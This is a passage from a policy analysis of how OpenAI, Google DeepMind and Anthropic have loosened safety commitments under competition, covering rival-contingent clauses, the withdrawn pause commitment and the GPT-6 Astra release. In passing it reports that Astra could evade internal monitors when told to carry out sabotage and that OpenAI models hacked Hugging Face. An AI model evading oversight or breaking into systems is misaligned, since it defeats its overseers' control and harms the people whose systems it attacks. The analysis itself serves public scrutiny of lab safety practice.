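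Shortened testing is among the easiest concessions for a lab to reverse, because the lab can give its next model more time. OpenAI partly did so in 2025, but the increase did not last, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has guaranteed outside testers a minimum period for every frontier release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three labs signed in 2025, says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. In-house tests may meet that standard even when outside testers get a week. A binding rule that reserved the 20 days for independent testers would delay each lab by about the same amount, so none could gain a competitive advantage by shortening the tests.

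## Clauses that let OpenAI and Google relax safeguards if rivals do

A lab that shortens a test to meet a launch date makes the concession in a hurry, often without admitting it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also provided for some concessions in advance. Each has a rival-contingent clause in its safety framework, a provision that lets the lab change its safeguards according to what other developers do. (Anthropic's policy has had an escape clause of its own.)

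The main argument for such a clause is that a rival can make a safeguard futile. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and then another company releases an equally capable model that refuses almost none. Attackers will switch to the other model, so OpenAI's refusals will protect few people. But OpenAI's filters will still block some legitimate work, and its monitoring will still use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

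This argument is strongest for misuse, because an attacker can choose between models. It is much weaker for misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developer's wishes. If one company's model might break into other people's computers unprompted, a second company's model that might do the same adds to the danger.

A clause could also deter carelessness. If a lab in the assurance game announces that it will hold back only while its rivals do, its rivals know that they will gain little by cutting their own safeguards. But labs may misread each other. If Lab B wrongly believes that Lab A has weakened its filters and weakens its own in response, Lab A then has a real reason to weaken its filters too. A good clause therefore requires strong proof that a rival has relaxed its safeguards, and limits the lab to relaxing its own by less than the rival did.

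### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

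The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
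4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI summarised the clause's conditions in its public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it promised to confirm that the risk had "actually changed". This is slightly more demanding than the framework's wording, because a rival's poorly safeguarded system may barely change the risk if hardly anyone can use it.

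OpenAI judges whether it has met every condition. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. Top leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The clause does not specify which body judges which condition.

Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had made an announcement, and could use whatever information it shared to partly check its claim to be more protective. The claim about overall risk would be much harder to check because it depends on what OpenAI counts as a meaningful increase. OpenAI might also struggle to confirm that a rival had been careless, since labs keep many details of their safeguards secret.

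OpenAI could meet all four conditions while comfortably ahead of its rivals, because none requires it to show that keeping its safeguards would make it lose customers or its place at the frontier. The clause therefore relies on the argument that keeping the safeguards would be futile. It leaves out the claim that they would make OpenAI fall behind, which is essential to the competitive-necessity defence.

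The framework also takes rivals' conduct into account in a less conspicuous way. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI has not promised to announce when this factor affects a decision. A careless rival could therefore lead the group to judge OpenAI's safeguards sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause.

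The clause is better on reversibility. If the careless rival tightens its safeguards, OpenAI must tighten its own to remain more protective, which would eventually return it to its old standard. But OpenAI set no deadline for this or date for reviewing an adjustment.

### Google's comparison with other models

Google DeepMind organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. When tests suggest a model is close to one of these levels, the company plans security measures to stop anyone stealing the model and deployment measures, such as monitoring and refusals, to stop people misusing it.

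Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) stated that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This clause covered the whole framework and specified no trigger or conditions for its use. Taken literally, it let Google abandon the entire framework because one competitor had not adopted similar protocols.

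Google dropped that sentence in September 2025, in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and moved the comparison with rivals into its rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Reviewers can now consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. Google can also call its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's.

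In version 2.0, Google also said it might pause development until it had adequate protections, but it omitted this from the corresponding passage in version 3.0. Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) called the new version the company's most comprehensive approach yet. It described a new category for manipulation and a more detailed risk assessment, but mentioned neither the comparison with rivals nor the omitted option to pause.

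In April 2026, Google kept the comparison in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* and applied parts of it to a new set of lower thresholds. Its reasons for relaxing the recommended security levels had also changed since version 2.0. Google said then that it might relax them if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, which would be some evidence that the capability was less dangerous than Google had feared. Version 3.1 instead gives the example of similar public models having weaker security, which could be true even if the capability is as dangerous as Google feared.

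Google is more careful than OpenAI in one respect. OpenAI's clause applies to all three of its categories, including AI that improves itself. Google lists rivals' deployment measures as a factor for misuse, but for models that could speed up or automate AI research, it looks at the model's own tendencies instead. This fits the limits of the futility argument. Google's comparison of security measures, however, covers both misuse and AI research.

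An unnamed "governance function" inside Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The rules allowing the comparison with rivals do not require Google to announce when it has relied on that comparison. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the new version an improvement overall but said its governance section was thin and the framework still relied on internal judgement.

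### How small steps raise the total

Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one decision changes, but a poor way to limit the combined effect of several labs' decisions. Suppose existing AI models create a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. Three labs each want to relax a safeguard, and each considers an increase of up to 0.25 percentage points too small to be meaningful.

| Lab relaxing a safeguard | Risk before | Added by this lab | Risk after | Total increase so far |
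|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1.0% | 0.2 points | 1.2% | 0.2 points |
| Lab B | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| Lab C | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 1.6% | 0.6 points |

Each lab can truthfully say it added only 0.2 points, but together the three changes raised the risk by more than half. A single lab that proposed all three at once would have failed its own test. If the labs did the same with every new model, the risk would reach 3.4% after four rounds, which would take 32 weeks at one release every eight weeks.

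OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the careless rival's would help, because it sets a minimum for them. It doesn't limit total risk, since a model with slightly better safeguards than the rival's can still add danger. The condition about overall risk could limit it, but only if OpenAI measured the increase from a fixed starting point, which the clause doesn't specify.

OpenAI and Google both use fixed baselines elsewhere. OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. If the labs in the example measured every increase from the original 1%, Lab B's change would already fail.

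Lab B could fairly object that Lab A had used nearly all the allowance. A fixed limit on shared risk has to be divided among the labs, and they cannot do that by each writing its own policy. They would need an agreement or a regulator.

### Astra and the "Critical" rating

No lab is known to have invoked a clause that lets it relax safeguards if rivals do. OpenAI would have had to announce doing so, so the lack of an announcement is evidence that it hasn't. But Google's comparison with rivals could affect a release without the public knowing.

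OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is the closest these clauses have come to being tested. On 7 August the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

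In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused only the work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 18 August, it was still saying it would update the framework later.

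OpenAI can argue that this followed its rule, because it had not yet confirmed the rating and was still specifying the safeguards. But a company that writes a standard while its best model awaits release has an incentive to write one the model can meet.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to find new flaws in a browser and turn them into a working attack. Staff then noticed that this build of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. But the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI could have cited that result to argue for the lower rating, and it deserves credit for not doing so.

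When OpenAI released Astra, it limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model, and said the monitoring could interrupt legitimate work. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

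OpenAI's public reasons do not include rivals' conduct. In its three announcements before the release, made in August and September, the company cited Astra's abilities, the state of its own safeguards and an incident in which other OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the hack until a week after it happened. That was reason enough to improve its monitoring, whatever its competitors did. The advisory group recommended the release and OpenAI's leadership approved it, using an internal report that the company published only in summary. The group is supposed to consider rivals' models in every such decision, so it may have discussed them, but there is no evidence that they lowered the standard for release.

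OpenAI probably had no grounds for using the clause anyway, because Anthropic, its closest competitor in this area, was also being cautious and had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April. Astra therefore shows that OpenAI would accept what it called "great cost and delays" during intense competition, but not what it would do if somebody released an equally capable model with no safeguards.

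### An announced exception or a silent breach

Max Tegmark's complaint that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" was about their conduct in general, but it fits these clauses. A safety framework is supposed to restrain a company when competition tempts it to take risks. A clause that depends on what rivals do lets the company choose to loosen that restraint in the same situation.

Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, shares this distrust. He doesn't trust the company to remain more protective than a careless rival, and he doesn't expect the advisory group or the board to stop its leaders from doing what they want. But he still thinks OpenAI's clause is good, because a promise to admit the change and share evidence is better than no promise. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

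The reply to the critics is that a lab under enough pressure will lower its safeguards whether or not its policy allows it, and that announcing an exception is better than quietly breaking the policy. OpenAI's record gives this some support. In the first version of its framework, the company promised independent audits of its evaluations, and Stein-Perlman says it ignored that commitment. An announcement would at least let employees, customers and legislators object. Other labs would also learn from it that OpenAI now considered a lower standard acceptable, but they would probably find that out eventually without it.

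This is a good defence of the clause OpenAI announced, but it does not cover OpenAI's routine consideration of baseline risk or Google's comparison with other models, since neither company has to tell anyone when these make a difference. OpenAI can also lower its requirements by rewriting the framework, as it did in the same revision when it stopped tracking the danger of highly persuasive AI. It argued that other policies dealt with persuasion better, an argument Mowshowitz found "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI announced that change but did not have to show that overall risk would stay the same or that it would remain more careful than its rivals.

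Tegmark's preferred remedy is law, and existing legal requirements may already limit OpenAI's use of its clause. In May 2026 the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. In that framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and its rules for accepting risk do not mention rivals' safeguards. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under its law. OpenAI could therefore meet all four of its own conditions for relaxing safeguards and still have to explain to the state why it released the model.

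## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if it could not protect them adequately. This pause commitment was the best-known part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and employees pointed to it when critics accused the company of racing. Anthropic withdrew the commitment on 24 February 2026. The company argued that a lab that paused alone would let less careful developers set the pace, but it acknowledged in the same document that this had not happened yet.

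### The original promise and its exceptions

Anthropic based the first version of the policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. A model that passed a capability threshold required the next level of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

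The exception for other developers' behaviour was narrow and would not have covered a competitor that merely had weaker safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI could help prevent it.

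In version 2, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. If another frontier developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. (OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later.)

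The changelog to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists smaller changes. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that a thief inside the company would do little to increase that danger. The argument is reasonable, but because Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it had to meet it, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company was correcting the standard or making an excuse.

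### What changed in version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two lists of safeguards for each dangerous capability. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Several of Anthropic's old obligations are now on the industry list.

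| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic pauses training or release | No general duty to pause |
| Theft of models by states | Anthropic must guard against it at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the industry; Anthropic promises ambitious security research |
| AI that automates research | Anthropic must make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A recommendation for the industry, at a much higher threshold |
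| Safety levels above ASL-3 | Anthropic looks two levels ahead, in little detail | No fixed levels |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Roadmap of safety goals |
| Rivals with better safeguards | No promise to match them | Promises to match them in some circumstances |

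So Anthropic did not remove any protection that it already had. It gave up obligations that would have applied to later, more dangerous models.

Anthropic changed its research threshold at a convenient time, just after it had struggled to show that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the old one. That threshold was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and on 10 February Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with one for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic had already written its report on Opus 4.6, so the change saved it no work on that model, but it no longer had to make an affirmative case for the models that followed.

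The most substantial addition is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must assess the total risk from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The reports must cover unreleased models that are significantly more dangerous than those already assessed. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the trust that helps choose the board's members. Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with its competitors' and list what it has done to encourage regulation.

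These reports can be frank. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour, but rated its other precautions as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if they did. A company would have been more reluctant to publish that second judgement if it had to pause whenever it could not show that risks were acceptable.

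The Roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could match the combined efforts of its public bug bounty participants at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was only moderately confident of meeting this goal by January 2027 and finished in October 2026. This is some evidence that a target can motivate a company without a commitment to pause if it misses, though Anthropic chose its goals partly because it thought it could reach them.

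### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the new threshold for automated research.

Under the first promise, if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second promise applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence that all competitors" with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it can. It also promises a "significant effort" to copy any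 competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but will "not necessarily delay" while it does so.

These conditions are close to a written strategy for the assurance game, in which a lab holds back as long as the others do. They are therefore better evidence for the constrained-actor account than a general statement of concern would be. A lab that wanted to race regardless of what its rivals did would have no reason to promise restraint when restraint meant giving up an advantage.

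But a great deal depends on what happens when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Suppose it has a model above the relevant threshold and its safeguards are not ready:

| What Anthropic can establish | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards | May go ahead | May go ahead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Must pause | Must delay until it matches them |
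| No rival is close | Must pause | Must delay while its lead lasts |
| It cannot tell | Must pause | May go ahead |

Under the old policy, Anthropic needed evidence that a rival was careless before it could relax, but now it has to hold back only if it has evidence that every close rival is careful or that no rival is close. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to decide which case applies, so the last row could be the most common one.

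Even if all of Anthropic's close competitors are careful, the promise may not take effect. Suppose there are three, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). One secretive competitor would release it from the promise.

The promise about a lead is also limited, because delaying uses up the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and considered three months a significant lead, it would delay for at most about three months while its nearest rival kept working. Three months might be enough to finish a set of filters, but probably not to secure a company against a foreign intelligence service.

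### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 it added that the appendix did not stop it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification, which is fair, since nothing in version 3.0 forbade a pause. The added text created no new obligation. Version 3.2 improved oversight by giving Anthropic's trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

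The other revisions mostly concerned thresholds. In February, a model crossed the upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make a weapon capable of far worse harm than past catastrophes. Since May, a model crosses it only if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. A model that helped experts a great deal but couldn't replace such a specialist might have crossed the threshold in February and not in May.

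Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated research, first in April and again in July. A model now crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic counts a doubling of the rate of progress as dramatic. In its example, threefold improvements in both computing power and algorithms produce a ninefold total improvement, and doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) over the same period.

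The July version specifies that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its usual rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without them. In that case, AI would have doubled the speed of research compared with what people could have done alone, but overall progress would not have accelerated. This choice is defensible because the company wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It also means that AI could take over most of the company's research before the promises in the appendix applied.

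Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the promises about competitors now apply to an actual model.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the following month. In a personal post published the same day as the new policy, he defended the policy and took significant responsibility for it.

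Karnofsky wanted the policy to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says a large voluntary pause was never a main goal. He thinks the old policy partly achieved the first aim, because the ASL-3 requirement led many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on filters they would otherwise have neglected.

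Karnofsky thinks the commitment worked badly for the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers by then. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions nearly equivalent to a pause. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone.

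Anthropic justified removing the commitment by citing a collective action problem. It wrote in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

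Karnofsky adds that the labs' situation is not a simple prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close to the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, these companies would not match Anthropic's restraint, and even a lab with assurance-game payoffs would then race. But Karnofsky declined to name them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are close enough or reckless enough to support his argument.

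Another of Karnofsky's reasons has little to do with rivals. When crossing a threshold triggers a very burdensome requirement, a company has an incentive to conclude that it is still below the threshold. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey on Opus 4.6 supports this. Karnofsky argues that people will assess risk more honestly when an inconvenient answer does not shut down the company's main project.

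Announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out how high it was, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but an uncertain crossing was weak evidence for politicians who had turned against regulation.

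Karnofsky thinks a pause in that climate would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He also suggests that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw. But a leader that has just given up its own promise to stop is less convincing when it asks others to stop.

Anthropic's evidence about security does not quite fit its conclusion. The announcement quotes a report in which RAND, an American research institute, calls its fifth and highest security level "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund single out the fourth level, which is meant to stop states from stealing models, as the standard that moved to the industry list. The quote does not show that the fourth level is also out of reach. The case for that rests mainly on Karnofsky's judgement about the timetable. He knows the company's systems far better than its critics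 do, but he also has a large personal stake in its success.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum used by many AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He had been asking them about the earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, and says they contrasted that vague understanding with the policy, which they presented as an explicit commitment.

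Unlike the dispute over the frontier, this one has a written record. In an online discussion of the policy's first version, a critic complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage about pausing, and called the criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger now says that he was explaining what the policy's conditions were, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. His words can be read that way, but few people would have done so at the time.

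Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more, writing that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement", and included himself in the criticism. Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange, adds that Anthropic benefited from the impression, since people decided whether to support or join the company partly based on it.

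Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. But he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had included language about competitors who did not adopt similar rules. He had discussed such escape clauses in his earlier writing. He expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, as other projects of his had. He also says he has seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He rejects the complaint that Anthropic can change its commitments whenever it likes, since this change took him a year of hard work.

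The escape clause is a weaker defence than it looks, because it allowed Anthropic to relax its commitment only if a rival had passed a threshold without proper safeguards, or was about to, and only if that put the world at serious risk. Version 3 lets Anthropic cross the threshold first, without showing that any rival has been careless. Anthropic wrote the clause when it was behind or level with its competitors. By February 2026 it was arguably in the lead. This made the clause much less useful, because a leading developer is the least likely to have a careless rival ahead of it.

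Anthropic's power to revise the commitment is a better defence, but only against the charge that it broke a rule in force. It changed the rule before the rule required a pause. However, its staff had used the commitment to reassure people, who understood revision to mean better tests and safeguards, not the end of the promise. By ordinary standards, withdrawing it was going back on its word, even if the terms allowed it.

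Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable", and should never have published it. He argues that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise, because otherwise its next commitments will be worth nothing. He particularly objects when employees describe the new policy's contents as things that Anthropic is "committed" to.

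### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund were initially "rather negative" about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own account would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They preferred the last option, and they worried less than other critics about losing the pause because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out.

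This is a sensible ranking, but the temptation to play down marginal risk remains. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals, as Kaplan did when he told TIME that Anthropic would not be "contributing any additional risk" in a world where others continued. The new policy at least makes this argument harder to use quietly, since the company would have to publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and trust.

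The two researchers list several concerns. If Anthropic discloses a high risk in a Risk Report, the disclosure will attract much less attention than a pause would have, or than a release in open violation of a pause commitment. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and some could copy the retreat without copying the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. It must get an outside review only if its trust asks for one, or if a model is highly capable and the public report omits important information.

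Chris Painter of METR feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic found its thresholds too vague to tell when it had crossed them, so they might not have set off an alarm either. But even a vague threshold can force a company to argue in public about whether a model has crossed it.

### The separate framework for California

Two months before it dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic published a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents the framework as the company's response to SB 53, the state law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The framework describes how Anthropic tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents.

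Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate whose list of complaints Amodei answered in October 2026, called this a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and said Anthropic was the first company to create one. He objected specifically that it contains no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. The omission matters because only the compliance framework binds Anthropic under California's law, and the company can put its fuller statements about internal models in the voluntary document.

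The framework does cover cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic left out of the categories in version 3. Even if Anthropic had put the pause commitment in the framework, it could have removed the commitment later, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. But Anthropic would have been legally required to justify the change, and breaking the commitment before making that change could have brought a penalty.

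According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both the rewritten policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety over the previous year far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. Amodei's examples included holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026).

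Those decisions are good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than winning. They do less to justify removing the pause commitment, and one of them counts against removing it. If Anthropic could hold back its best model for four months and still lead the field, at least a short pause was feasible. Flexibility is also an odd reason to give up a promise that was meant to limit flexibility. Karnofsky makes a better version of the argument, that rules written years in advance can bind a company to the wrong safeguards. That supports changing the safeguards before changing the duty to have them.

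### Acting before competition required it

Anthropic's explanation makes this the hardest concession to defend as a competitive necessity. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while the others race on, "has not yet arisen". The old policy had not yet forced it to pause, so keeping the promise in February 2026 would have done little or no harm to its position at the frontier. Karnofsky says that he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design, and that neither a high present risk nor any new discovery about politics prompted the change.

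A defender can reply that Anthropic had to plan ahead. If the thresholds were two years away or less, its security teams needed to know whether they were working towards an impossible standard or a merely difficult one. That is a good reason to change the teams' instructions, but Anthropic could have given them realistic targets and still kept a general promise not to go ahead with unacceptable risks until a rival's conduct triggered the exception.

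Karnofsky considered having Anthropic draft the new policy and keep it in reserve until it needed the escape clause, and he says this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because he thought the Roadmap's achievable goals were incompatible with the old requirements. Anthropic could also have let outside experts judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would have reduced the incentive to deny it without removing the consequences. Williams and Freund suggest setting minimum spending or staffing for the Roadmap's goals and requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability. Karnofsky has also written a private document about when he thinks Anthropic should pause on its own. If the company had published such a document, outsiders could have held it to those terms.

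Waiting would have been less candid. A company that abandons a promise only when it becomes hard to keep looks worse than one that gives notice, and Mowshowitz, who is otherwise harshly critical of the change, credits Anthropic for announcing it early. Anthropic could have given notice even earlier. Thomas says that staff were discussing something like version 3 by January 2025 and that a draft close to the final one had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. During that time, the published policy still promised a pause.

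Anthropic handled reversibility better here than it had with Gulf investment, because it wrote down when it would return to a stricter standard. However, it has to know a lot about its rivals before those conditions bind it. It can also choose to be careful even when they don't, as it did in November 2026 when it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt its own interests.

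A lab that justifies its conduct by a collective action problem has a strong duty to seek a remedy, and in February Anthropic had not met it. Williams and Freund thought that its advocacy fell short of what its own argument required. Max Tegmark was harsher, telling Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". The charge fits Anthropic less well than most, since it had endorsed SB 53, but that law requires developers only to disclose their safety practices, not to pause. Anthropic called for a verifiable pause mechanism only in June, over three months after giving up its own commitment. That autumn it also shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, and Amodei agreed that the company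 could have handled it better.

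## Military work and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On 24 February 2026, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, who gave Anthropic three days to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment the same day, probably by coincidence. It refused Hegseth's demand, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. Google and OpenAI had already given up their own limits on military work.

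### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's military ban

Google made its pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company let its Maven contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

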